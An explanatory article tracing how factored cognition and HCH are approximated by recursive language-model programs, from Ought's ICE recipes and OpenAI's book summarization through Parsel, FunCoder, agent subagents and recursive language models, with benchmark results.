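A self-call can carry out a single step of a search. For example, a program might subtract 9 from 13 and then prompt a fresh copy of the model with "Can you make 24 from 4, 4 and 10?" If the copy answers no, the program tries another first step. Yang and colleagues trained a model to search for solutions to logic puzzles by backtracking through self-calls of this kind. Here "trees of subproblems" is a fair description, because the remaining numbers are a smaller puzzle that a copy can solve without being given the earlier steps.

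Such a program has only OR branches, yet it resembles HCH more than Tree of Thoughts does. The copy receives one smaller question and returns its answer to the node that called it, which then determines the next step. Hugh could work the same way, because HCH's definition doesn't require him to split questions into parts. He can have copies try rival approaches and then choose among the results himself.

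### A test for a new system

You can tell whether a system is searching or splitting by imagining that one result is deleted at a node with several branches. If another branch could still supply a complete answer, the branches are alternatives. If the other branches couldn't make up for the missing result, they are parts of a decomposition. The comparison with HCH also depends on where the results go, since in HCH they return to the node that asked for them.

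| System | If one branch disappears | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chains, any correct one counts | Another chain can still succeed | A checker |
| Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 | Another line can still succeed | A search program guided by a scorer |
| School trip | The total is wrong | The node that asked |
| Tarau's system | Another alternative can replace a lost alternative, but nothing replaces a lost subgoal | A logic solver |
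| Game of 24 by self-calls | Another first step can still succeed | The node that asked |

Majority voting runs the model on the same question many times and returns the most common answer. This doesn't split the question, because each branch answers all of it, so deleting one branch still leaves complete answers from the others. The case is less obvious because every branch counts toward the result, as in a decomposition.

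The test works best on a record of actual calls, applied at more than one node, because a program that lets the model write its own subquestions may split one question into parts, then send the next question whole to five copies and choose among their replies.

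## What have developer-written recursive programs achieved?

In many of the earliest self-calling programs, as in the ten-line transit program, a developer specified the recursion by hand. OpenAI used such a program in 2021 to summarise whole novels, and Ought later used others to answer questions about medical trials. Most of these programs ran on versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, which could usually take in only 2,000 to 4,000 tokens at once, so developers often had to split long documents to fit.

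### The amplification recipe

*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), a tutorial written for Ought, implements the task-splitting part of iterated amplification as a short Python recipe with the same structure as the transit program. Above depth 0, the model first writes two to five subquestions that must each make sense without the original question. The program runs the recipe on all of them in parallel, with the depth reduced by one, and the model then answers the original question with those answers above it as background. At depth *k*, the recipe computes Mₖ with GPT-3 in Hugh's place.

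The tutorial's example question is "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" At depth 0, GPT-3 answered that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. At depth 1, it answered that the evidence was mixed, since some studies found better memory and reaction time and others found no significant effect. At depth 2, it answered that the evidence was inconclusive and more research was needed. If the model writes five subquestions every time, these three runs take 1, 7 and 37 model calls.

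The later answers are more cautious and probably better, but splitting the question may have contributed little to this. GPT-3's subquestions included "What is creatine?" and "What is cognition?", which hardly help, and "How does creatine affect cognition?", which rephrases the original question. In a sample run, the answer to that last subquestion already mentioned mixed evidence, memory and reaction time, so a root that received it would have had little to add. Asking the original question again is close to the strategy that fails in HCH, where Hugh passes each question on unchanged, except that here a counter ends the recursion. Stuhlmüller and colleagues present the example as a demonstration and give no scores.

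Some of the recipe's exercises for the reader would bring it closer to HCH by removing two limits it shares with the transit program. The model would choose each subquestion after reading the replies to earlier ones, and it would decide when to stop splitting questions. Other exercises give each node the larger question it is helping to answer, or let it run calculations and search the web, which would help with facts like the height of the Eiffel Tower.

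### People and models in ICE

The recipe runs on the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), Ought's open-source Python library for programs made of many model calls. In ICE's machine mode, a language model answers each prompt. In human mode, a person types the replies. In augmented mode, the person gets the model's reply as a default and can change it.

Human mode comes closest to HCH in one respect, because a person does the thinking at every node. But one person working through the depth-2 creatine run would answer up to 37 prompts and remember the earlier ones, whereas each of Hugh's copies starts fresh. Stuhlmüller and colleagues note that humans are the only agents in ICE that carry hidden state from one call to the next. Giving each prompt to a different person would restore the isolation, but then the nodes would no longer share one policy. Using a language model avoids both problems,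 because a developer can start as many identical copies as the budget allows.

ICE also keeps a trace, a record of every function call in a run with its inputs and outputs. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes three views of the trace. One shows the calls as an expandable tree, another lists them in a table that the developer can sort and filter, and a third shows the exact prompt, reply and source code of a single call. With these, a developer can follow a wrong answer down to the node that caused it, even in a run with thousands of calls. However, the model's written reasoning in the trace may not be what actually produced each reply.

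### Summaries of whole books

The largest of these early experiments was OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), which Christiano co-authored. The researchers wanted people to be able to supervise a task that takes too long to check. Their paid labelers took an average of more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour or more to write a summary, over 50 times as long as the work at a single node in the tree of smaller tasks they used instead.

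An ordinary program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 200 passages for an average book. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into a new text for the model to summarise, and repeats this step until one summary covers the whole book. The resulting tree of summaries usually has a depth of 3. Its shape depends only on the length of the book, not on any decision by the model.

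Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for passages and for summaries of summaries, but using one model at every level worked better. Training on only the first subtree, one upper node and the passages below it, worked about as well as training on the whole tree. This is some evidence that HCH's requirement of one policy everywhere is practical, because what a model learns at a few nodes can carry over to the rest. It helps that every node here has nearly the same job, which wouldn't be true of the transit question.

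The nodes are less isolated than in weak HCH. Each node also gets summaries of earlier parts of the book from its own level, as many as fit, because a passage from chapter 20 makes little sense alone. Each node also has information from the model's training that isn't in its active context. When Wu and colleagues renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, a name that no longer appeared in the text.

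Labelers first wrote summaries for single nodes, and the model learned to imitate them. Labelers then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and reinforcement learning trained the model to produce the preferred kind more often. Each summary was scored only on how well it summarized the text given to that node, so a passage summary earned no extra reward for improving the summary of the whole book. Wu and colleagues describe the method as an instance of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. It is also fairly close to Christiano's max-HCH, because the people who scored the upper nodes relied on summaries the model had written at lower nodes.

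Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which it had never encountered. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. The model also set a record on BookSum, an existing test of book summaries.

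Summaries of whole books got much lower ratings than the work at any individual level. Errors accumulated on the way up, and they were harder to correct because labelers were told to judge each summary only against the text it was made from. At an upper node, this meant treating the summaries below as true. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people and the model check the book when those summaries looked confused, but the short context window prevented this. In strong HCH, a node could go back to the book by following a reference to the chapter.

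Splitting the book into passages caused some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". The final summary can also completely miss a slow build-up of resentment if each sign of it is too small to include in a chapter summary. All six nonfiction books in the test were among the 11 whose summaries had the best average ratings, which fits this explanation because novels tend to depend more on connections between distant scenes.

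A small side experiment suggests a partial remedy. Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to the prompt at every node, so that the model could look for the answer from the bottom of the tree upwards. By their own grading, the final text then contained correct answers to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 when the nodes wrote ordinary summaries. This is closer to HCH, where the lower nodes get questions chosen for the root's purpose. But each new question requires another pass through the whole book.

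### Word lists, commands and arithmetic

Two methods from 2022 split much smaller tasks by prompting a model without training it further. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model first lists easier subproblems and then solves them in order, with all the earlier answers in its prompt. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", it solves "think, machine" to get "ke" and then adds "g".

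With 12 words in the list, least-to-most prompting was right 74% of the time, compared with 32% for chain of thought. Giving the chain-of-thought prompt more examples raised its score only to 38%. The gap was larger on SCAN, a test in which the model turns commands like "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On commands with longer action sequences, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain of thought scored 16.2%. Both methods used the same examples of how to translate a command, but least-to-most prompting also had a stage for splitting the command.

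On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, the advantage of least-to-most prompting over chain of thought nearly vanished, at 62.4% against 60.9%. Chain of thought was slightly ahead on two-step problems, while least-to-most prompting was six points ahead on problems with at least five steps. In this test the model wrote its subproblems and solutions in a single reply, so it made no self-calls. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every problem it had failed if a person wrote the decomposition. They weren't surprised, since someone who can split a problem into parts they can solve has practically solved it.

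For factored cognition, that finding suggests that the model could already do most of the small steps and that choosing them was the hard part. Christiano and colleagues had left this choice out of their 2018 experiments by using a hand-written algorithm to split the tasks. The prompts also didn't transfer well between subjects. An example of how to split an arithmetic problem was little help with a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so a person had to write new examples.

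Least-to-most prompting solves subproblems in a sequence, but *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) allows recursion. A prompt has the model write the next subquestion and name a "handler" to answer it. The handler can be another prompt with its own examples, a search engine, an ordinary function or the same prompt again. To reverse the list "newspaper, glasses, laptop, bottle", the program splits it in half, calls itself on each half to get "glasses, newspaper" and "bottle, laptop", and joins the results in the opposite order. Once a list has three items or fewer, the model reverses it directly with a short chain of thought.

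Khot and colleagues used recursive calls to let a weak version of GPT-3 reverse lists longer than those in its examples, which it couldn't do with an ordinary chain of thought. They also had the model write out the whole recursive procedure in one chain, but this failed because the text became too long and convoluted. The comparison is useful because both versions used the same decomposition, but only the recursive calls gave each part a separate, small context. However, a stronger GPT-3 could already do the task without recursion, so the recursion mainly made up for a weak model.

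Most of their other programs look less like HCH. Each handler has its own instructions and examples, so the nodes share a policy only if the choice of handler counts as part of the question. Some of the largest gains had little to do with splitting up the problem. When a separate call read the final number out of a finished chain of thought, the score on GSM8K rose from 36% to about 51%, because the original program often missed correct answers that were in an unexpected format.

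### Questions about medical trials

Ought tried using decomposition to improve Elicit, its research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. Reppert and colleagues began with a simple program and ran it on papers for which they had the correct answers. When it failed, they used ICE to find the step responsible. They split that step into smaller ones, gave it more context, or rewrote its prompt, and tested the program again.

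One task was to determine whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. Elicit's existing program picked the most relevant paragraph in the paper and had GPT-3 answer from it. It misclassified 14 trials in the test set, all of which used a placebo, because the paragraph it picked didn't make this clear. The new program had two branches. One listed the groups in the trial, described each and checked whether any got a placebo. The other applied the same yes-or-no question to every paragraph in the paper and combined the answers with a fixed rule.

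| Method | Was there a placebo? (48 trials) | What was it? (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, then answer | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |
| Final decomposition | 98% | 65% |

The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" did almost as well. The traces showed that nearly all the improvement came from checking every paragraph. The branch about groups, whose reasoning was closer to a careful reader's, contributed almost nothing. Whenever it found a likely placebo, it also concluded that participants might be able to tell which treatment they were getting, so it answered "unclear". It gave this answer even for a trial whose paper described identical bottles with identical labels.

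The task of describing the placebo gives better evidence for decomposition, because keywords hardly helped and the relevant details were often scattered through the paper. But the increase from 25% to 65% is a difference of only eight trials.

Reppert and colleagues also used larger test sets. Accuracy at describing how well participants had followed the treatment rose from 53% to 70% over 135 answers. The same program raised accuracy from 38% to 69% on 100 questions about language-processing papers, a subject it wasn't designed for. But roughly half of each gain came from putting worked examples in the final prompt, which doesn't require splitting the task. The rest came from choosing better paragraphs. Reppert and colleagues say their decompositions helped mostly by making better use of long texts. Models can now read a whole paper in one call, so the results are weak evidence that such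 decompositions would still help.

These programs are quite distant approximations of HCH. The developer wrote a different prompt for each step, and some versions used a smaller model to pick paragraphs. Fixed rules combined many of the replies, and a node couldn't make extra calls when its question was too hard. People supervised individual steps, as in the book experiment, but here they used what they learned to rewrite the program instead of training the model.

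### What became of ICE and hand-written recipes

Ought released ICE and the tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*, together in October 2022, hoping that other people would write their own recipes. Both are still available in 2026. On the code-sharing site GitHub, ICE has 563 stars, which are users' bookmarks, and 70 copies made by other developers, a modest following for a programming tool. The *Factored Cognition Primer* still claims to teach techniques that are likely to stay relevant as models improve.

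The basic technique is still relevant, but developers now play a smaller part in it. Reppert and colleagues expected models to take over splitting tasks, finding errors and revising the programs, eventually while a task was still running. Recursive language models now do part of this, although some developers still write the recursion by hand in 2026. Reppert and colleagues also warned that, without better tools, outcome training would "eventually crush" methods based on supervising each step. They thought hand-written decomposition was ahead in early 2023 only because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call.

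## How do agents split programming and planning tasks into self-calls?

Programmers divided their work into small, mostly independent pieces long before anyone called this factored cognition. A programmer can write a function that calls other functions that don't exist yet, as long as each missing one has a name, a list of inputs and a description of what it should return. Each missing function is then a subtask, and whoever writes it doesn't need to know what the rest of the program is for.

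Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus*, give the example of a function that adds up the factors two numbers have in common. The numbers 12 and 18 share the factors 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the function should return 12. A model could begin like this:

```python
def sum_common_factors(a, b):
    return sum_common(find_factors(a), find_factors(b))

def find_factors(x):
    """List every whole number that divides x, smallest first."""
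    raise NotImplementedError

def sum_common(xs, ys):
    """Add up the numbers in xs that also appear in ys."""
    raise NotImplementedError
```

The top function is finished except for the two helpers it relies on. The tree has three nodes because `find_factors` has to be written only once, though the top function uses it twice. Each node returns code instead of an answer, so no node computes the total for 12 and 18. The finished program computes it when somebody runs it, without calling a language model.

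A computer can also test a single node if that node is code. For example, it can run `find_factors(12)` and compare the result with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The transit tree's estimate of maintenance costs has no such test. But somebody has to supply the expected results for the code, and a model that writes its own tests can get them wrong.

### Parsel

An early OpenAI code model called Codex could write simple operations on text, but it failed much more often when a task chained many of them together. Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Parsel*, tried to fix this by having a model write each function separately. Their system works in three steps:

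1. A model writes a plan in ordinary English and translates it into a list of function descriptions. The list shows which functions use which others, and it can include tests.
2. For each description, a model writes several versions of the function. Its prompt contains the names and descriptions of any helpers, but not their code.
3. An ordinary program combines the versions and runs the tests.

If all three functions in the example have tests, Parsel starts at the leaves, finding a version of `find_factors` that passes and then one of `sum_common`, before testing the top function with those helpers. With eight versions of each function, this takes at most 24 checks. If only the top function has a test, a failure doesn't reveal which helper is at fault, so Parsel may have to try all 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations. This can still be worthwhile, because the model writes only about as much code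 as it would for eight complete programs, and running a short program takes far less compute than generating one.

When functions call each other, Parsel has to search for working versions of them together, because none can run without the others. It searches jointly only within each such group, so the number of combinations doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the whole program. The search forms an AND/OR tree, because the program needs every function but only one working version of each.

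Parsel solved 25.5% of the competition-level problems in the APPS collection, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier method. When Zelikman and colleagues had Codex write whole Python programs from the same English plans, with the same budget for generating code, it solved only 6% of a 100-problem sample. The gain therefore came from writing the functions separately and recombining them, rather than from the plan alone.

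On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, Parsel with GPT-4 raised the best published score from 67% to 85%. But GPT-4 scored 81% without splitting the exercises into parts, when it wrote 32 whole programs for each exercise and used model-written tests to choose one. Most of the improvement therefore came from making many attempts and testing them.

One of the researchers, an experienced competitive programmer, wrote the function descriptions for ten competition problems, and Parsel solved five of them. When GPT-3 wrote the descriptions, Parsel solved two. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with what Zhou and colleagues found for least-to-most prompting, where the model could do the steps once a person had chosen them.

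Parsel's basic design still differs from HCH. The model plans the entire tree before any function is written, and a node can't add a new helper if its function turns out to be harder than expected.

### FunCoder

Chen and colleagues designed their system, FunCoder, so that every node can split its own task. To write a function, it does the following:

1. The model drafts the function and invents any helpers it wants, giving only their names, inputs and descriptions.
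2. FunCoder runs this whole procedure on each helper that has no code yet.
3. The model writes the original function again, several times over, now with the finished helpers in its prompt.
4. FunCoder runs the different versions on sample inputs and keeps the one that agrees most with the others.

In the example, the first draft leads to two calls, one for each helper. If the model writes `find_factors` without inventing further helpers, that node is a leaf. There is no counter like the one in the transit program, so a branch ends when the model treats a function as simple enough to write directly.

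In step 1, the model writes the first draft without knowing exactly how its helpers will behave. Step 3 corrects for this and also brings FunCoder closer to HCH, where Hugh writes his answer after hearing from his copies.

Step 4, which Chen and colleagues call functional consensus, takes the final choice away from the node and gives it to a vote. The similarity of two versions, *f* and *g*, is the share of sample inputs on which they return the same output:

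sim(*f*, *g*) = (number of inputs *x* where *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)) / (number of inputs)

FunCoder adds up each version's similarity to all the others and keeps the version with the highest total. Suppose there are three versions of `find_factors` and the sample inputs are 6, 9, 12 and 16. Versions A and B are correct. Version C looks for pairs of factors and lists the square root twice, so it returns 1, 3, 3, 9 for the number 9. C agrees with A and B on 6 and 12 but not on 9 and 16, so its similarity to each is 0.5. A and B each score 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, C scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and FunCoder discards C. If it had kept C, the top function would have returned 97 instead of 91 for the inputs 36 and 36.

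Voting can't catch a mistake that most versions share. Chen and colleagues still preferred voting to model-written tests, because they found that when a program failed such tests, the tests were often wrong. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, FunCoder scored 85.4% with voting and 80.5% with model-written tests.

In the same experiment, GPT-3.5 scored 68.3% when it wrote each program in one go. Splitting programs into functions raised this to 72.6%, rewriting each function with its finished helpers raised it to 78.7%, and the vote added the rest of FunCoder's gain. The full method used about six times as many tokens as a single attempt, so CodeT, which generates 11 whole programs and selects one with model-written tests, is a fairer comparison. CodeT scored 81.1%.

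FunCoder had a larger lead on harder problems from programming competitions, where GPT-3.5 solved 31.4% with FunCoder and 23.2% with CodeT. But it solved none of the problems in the hardest category with either method. These scores and Parsel's come from outdated models, so they are weak evidence about whether a current model would benefit from the same split.

### Agents that split a task partway through

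In programming, a missing function is easy to spot, but an agent acting in an environment may not know that a task needs splitting until it has tried it. In *ADaPT* (2023), a model first attempts the whole task, and the program splits it only if the attempt fails. Each subtask goes through the same procedure in a child call, which receives the subtask in words and reports whether it succeeded.

TextCraft, one of the three environments in the experiments, is a text game about making items from recipes. A ladder, for example, is made from sticks, which are made from planks, which are made from logs. A strong model may do all this in one attempt. When a weaker model fails, the program gives it "make sticks" as a separate task, and splits that again if necessary. The depth of the tree of calls therefore depends on both the task and the model, much as it would depend on Hugh's judgement in HCH.

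ADaPT beat earlier methods by up to 33 percentage points on TextCraft, 28.3 on ALFWorld (a simulated household) and 27 on WebShop (a simulated online shop). But splitting a task only after an attempt fails has drawbacks. The program uses computation on every failed attempt, it can't split a task if the model wrongly believes it has succeeded, and a failed attempt may leave the environment worse than before, for instance by using up logs it needs.

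*THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) lets a model split a task without failing at it first. It treats the model's output as a thread, a computing term for one running sequence of instructions. At any point the model can carry on to the end or start child threads, which can start their own. A child receives a piece of the parent's work, such as a step of reasoning or a fact to look up, and returns only the text the parent needs to continue. The model learns when to do this from a few examples in its prompt, without the outcome training that some later systems use. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, THREAD set records on the same three environments and on two sets of questions about data. With smaller models, it beat other methods by 10 to 50 points.

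*ReDel* (2024) introduced a toolkit for building systems of this kind. Delegation is a tool that an agent can use whenever it chooses. The parent writes instructions for the child, and the child's final message goes back to the parent. ReDel also logs every event and displays the run in a web interface, much as ICE does with its traces. Logging and display are more useful here than in a hand-written recipe, because the developer doesn't know in advance what the tree of calls will look like.

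### Subagents in Claude Code and Codex

Delegation has since become a common feature of coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands until it finishes a programming job. It can launch another model run, called a subagent, to do part of that job. In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described subagents as widely supported. Two of the main coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which shares its name with the older model that Parsel used.

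In Claude Code, Claude decides when to delegate and writes a message describing the task. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, an ordinary subagent starts with that message, its own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's instruction file and a snapshot of recent changes to the code. It doesn't see the parent's conversation or the files the parent has read. It returns only its final report, which keeps long logs and search results out of the parent's context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends delegating when a task involves exploring at least ten files or has three or more independent parts.

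An ordinary subagent is nearly as isolated as a node in weak HCH, but it shares files with other agents. Opening a file is much like following a reference in strong HCH. Editing a file is riskier because another agent may depend on it. OpenAI advises caution when several agents edit code at once. Claude Code can give a subagent a separate copy of the project, which comes close to Ought's rule against overwriting what another copy relies on. Claude can also resume most finished subagents, as Hugh can in strong HCH.

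Claude Code has another kind of subagent, called a fork, which inherits the parent's whole conversation. A fork is a more literal copy of its parent than other subagents are, since it has the same model, instructions and history. But it is less like one of Hugh's copies, which start with only the question.

The nodes don't always run the same policy. A subagent uses its parent's model by default, but Claude or the user can choose a cheaper one, and each type of subagent has its own instructions. Codex also lets a child inherit its parent's model or use another. In June 2026, Codex started subagents only when the user asked for them. By September, it also started them when a project's instruction files called for them, and the Ultra setting in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work let the model delegate without being asked.

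Whether a subagent can launch its own subagents depends on the product, and in Claude Code the default changed three times between June and November 2026:

| Product | Date | Can a subagent launch subagents by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | June 2026 | Yes, to five levels |
| Claude Code | July 2026 | No, but the user could allow it |
| Claude Code | November 2026 | Yes, to three levels below the main conversation |
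| Codex | June 2026 | No, but the user could allow it |
| OpenAI's multi-agent service for developers (test version) | Late 2026 | Yes, with no fixed limit on depth |

Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) dates the first of these changes to the week of June 8, and Anthropic (2026) said the five-level cap was meant to prevent runaway trees. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reported in July that the release turned nesting off by default and limited Claude Code to 20 subagents running at once. By November, Anthropic had turned nesting back on and was suggesting uses for it, such as a reviewer that launches a separate checker for each problem it finds.

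OpenAI's June Codex documentation, *Subagents*, explains why a company might want a low limit on nesting depth. With deeper nesting, a broad instruction to delegate can lead each agent to launch several more, which adds expense and delay and makes the run hard to predict. This is a practical version of the problem readers raised about HCH, where every copy of Hugh passes the question on. By September, OpenAI had removed the depth setting from the documentation, leaving only the setting for how many agents could be open at once.

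### Scripts that launch agents

In late May 2026, Anthropic released another way for Claude Code to delegate, called dynamic workflows. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes it as Claude writing its own harness, or scaffold, for the task at hand. Instead of launching subagents one decision at a time, Claude writes a JavaScript program that launches them. A short one might look like this, where `fileList` specifies the format of the first reply:

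```javascript
const found = await agent('Which source files handle dates?',
                          { schema: fileList })
const reports = await pipeline(found.files, f =>
  agent(`Look for time-zone mistakes in ${f}.`))
return await agent('Merge these and put the worst first:\n'
                   + reports.filter(Boolean).join('\n'))
```

The first agent finds the files, a separate agent examines each one, and a last agent combines the reports. The number of agents therefore isn't known until the first one replies. The `filter` step drops the results of any agents that failed.

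With ordinary subagents, every report enters Claude's context window, and Claude decides what to do next. In a workflow, the script stores the reports and determines the next step, and Claude receives only the final result. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* says a run can involve dozens or hundreds of agents, with at most 16 working at once by default and 1,000 in total. Claude can also write scripts in which agents try to refute one another's findings, or that keep searching until two rounds in a row find nothing new.

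A workflow is close to a recipe in ICE, except that the model writes it for one task. The script can respond to a surprising report only in ways that Claude anticipated, a drawback it shares with the combining programs that Ought decided against. Claude can partly get around this by running several workflows in a row and rethinking the plan between them. For example, it might run one to understand the code, one to change it and one to check the result. Only the main conversation can do this, because Claude Code doesn't let subagents start workflows.

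## How do recursive language models work, and how well do they do?

Even in a dynamic workflow, the user's request and anything pasted into it take up room in Claude's context window. A recursive language model (RLM), as described in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), keeps that text outside the window too. The system stores everything the user sends as a variable in a REPL, and the model can read this variable only by writing code. Like an ordinary language model, an RLM takes in text and returns text, but the text can be much longer than the model's context window.

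### The loop

Take the 900-page contract again, and suppose the user asks how many of its clauses put a duty on the buyer. The contract is about 600,000 tokens long, and GPT-5, the main model in the experiments, can take in 272,000. The RLM works as follows:

1. The scaffold starts a REPL, stores the question and the contract in a variable called `prompt`, and adds a function that sends text to a model and returns the reply.
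2. The root receives a short description of `prompt`, with its length, its first few lines and how to get at the rest. The question comes first, so the root can read it there.
3. The root writes some code, and the scaffold runs it in the REPL, which keeps any variables that the code creates.
4. The scaffold adds the code to the root's context, along with the length and the beginning of whatever the code printed.
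5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code sets a variable called `Final`. The scaffold then sends the contents of `Final` to the user.

The root might begin by printing part of a page, to find out how the contract marks its clauses. Its next piece of code could be this:

```python
replies = []
for clause in prompt.split("\nClause ")[1:]:
    replies.append(model("Does this clause put a duty on the buyer? "
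                         "Answer yes or no.\n" + clause))
print(len(replies), replies[:5])
```

If the contract has 1,200 clauses, this loop makes 1,200 model calls of about 500 tokens each. Only the code, the number 1,200 and the first five replies enter the root's context. If those five are "Yes." with a capital letter and a full stop, the root can allow for that when it counts the replies and stores the total in `Final`.

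Without the cutoff on printed text in step 4, the root could print the whole contract and fill its window. If each turn adds at most 2,000 tokens, a window of 272,000 tokens has room for 136 turns. But each turn can launch any number of model calls, so the limit on turns doesn't limit how much text the whole system reads.

In one run, GPT-5 had to search 1,000 documents, totaling 8.3 million tokens, for the winner of a beauty pageant held at the thirteenth anniversary of a town festival named after a fish stew. GPT-5 guessed some likely Filipino dishes and place names, searched all the documents for them with ordinary code, and found a promising article. It made one model call to read the article and name the winner, and two more to check the answer. The run cost $0.079, and most of the documents were never read by a model.

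### What an agent with a sub-call tool lacks

Many agents can run code and call other models, so an RLM may not sound new. Zhang and colleagues compare it with a typical agent of that kind and identify three differences:

- **Where the prompt is.** The typical agent starts with the whole prompt in its context window. The contract wouldn't fit, so the scaffold would have to summarise it or drop parts.
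- **Where the answer is.** The typical agent writes its answer token by token, so the answer can't be longer than its window. An RLM can return a long list that its code put together from thousands of replies.
- **What makes the calls.** The typical agent has one tool for running code and a separate one for calling a model, so it has to write out every call. For the contract, that means 1,200 requests, each with a clause copied into it. An RLM needs only a short loop.

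Zhang and colleagues think the last difference may matter most. It also separates RLMs from THREAD and ReDel, in which the parent writes out each child's instructions itself. It is less unusual than it was in 2025, because Claude Code's dynamic workflows also let code launch the agents.

### How the work grows with length

How much work it takes to answer a question about a long document depends on the question. A single clause can settle which country's law governs a contract, however many other clauses there are. Counting the buyer's duties takes work proportional to the number of clauses. Checking whether any two clauses contradict each other could mean comparing every pair, which is 719,400 comparisons for 1,200 clauses and about 2.9 million for twice as many. Computer scientists call these three kinds of growth constant, linear and quadratic.

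Zhang and colleagues chose a test for each. S-NIAH hides one phrase or number in a mass of unrelated text, so the work stays roughly constant as the input grows. In OOLONG, a benchmark by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), the work grows linearly, because the model has to classify the items in a long list and then answer questions about the totals. Zhang and colleagues used the part with lists of trivia questions, each with a date and a user number. One task asks whether questions with a number as the answer are more common than questions that ask for a description. The questions aren't labeled by type, so the model has to work out the type of each one from its meaning.

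Zhang and colleagues made OOLONG-Pairs from the same data to test how models handle work that grows quadratically with input length. A typical task is to list every pair of users who have both asked at least one question whose answer is a number or a place. GPT-5 handled S-NIAH well even on very long inputs, but it got worse as OOLONG's lists grew, and it failed on OOLONG-Pairs at much shorter lengths. This decline, which researchers call "context rot", begins long before the context window is full.

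In OOLONG-Pairs, though, only the answers have to grow quadratically. All 20 tasks set conditions on each user separately, so a program can classify each question once and then pair up the users with ordinary code. In one run, a model classified 787 questions in batches, found 131 users who met the condition, and used a Python loop to write out all 8,515 pairs. Finding contradictions in a contract would be a harder test, because the model would have to judge two clauses together.

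### Results with GPT-5

The May 2026 revision of the paper compares several other systems with an RLM of depth 1, where the root can call models that can't make further calls themselves. Two of the other tests in the table involve a fixed number of relevant documents. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about large collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus asks questions like the one about the festival. Scores are percentages, with the average cost per task in brackets.

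| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| CodeAct with model calls | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| OpenCode, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
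| Claude Code, prompt in a file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

Compaction means summarising the text whenever the context window fills up. CodeAct is an agent that can call models from its code but has the whole prompt in its window. OpenCode is a coding agent like Claude Code.

On every test, the RLM scored higher than GPT-5 alone did. GPT-5's zero on BrowseComp-Plus means little, since the documents don't fit into its context window. The OOLONG result is more informative because the list does fit, and the RLM still scored 56.0 to GPT-5's 44.0.

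The RLM's advantage over coding agents is much less general. When OpenCode had the prompt in a file, it did slightly better than the RLM on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. On OOLONG it was four points behind, or about two of the 50 tasks. The RLM was far ahead of everything else only on OOLONG-Pairs. Some of that lead comes from storing the prompt and the answer as variables, since a version with no model calls scored 43.9.

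Some of the comparisons are also uneven. Compaction used GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, to write the summaries because GPT-5 would have cost too much. But the two models did about equally well as summarizers in a check on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 instead of GPT-5.

The cost of an RLM run varied widely. On OOLONG, it averaged $0.43 with a standard deviation of $0.85. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs went on for a very long time without finding an answer. Runs could also be slow, because the scaffold waited for each model call to finish before starting the next.

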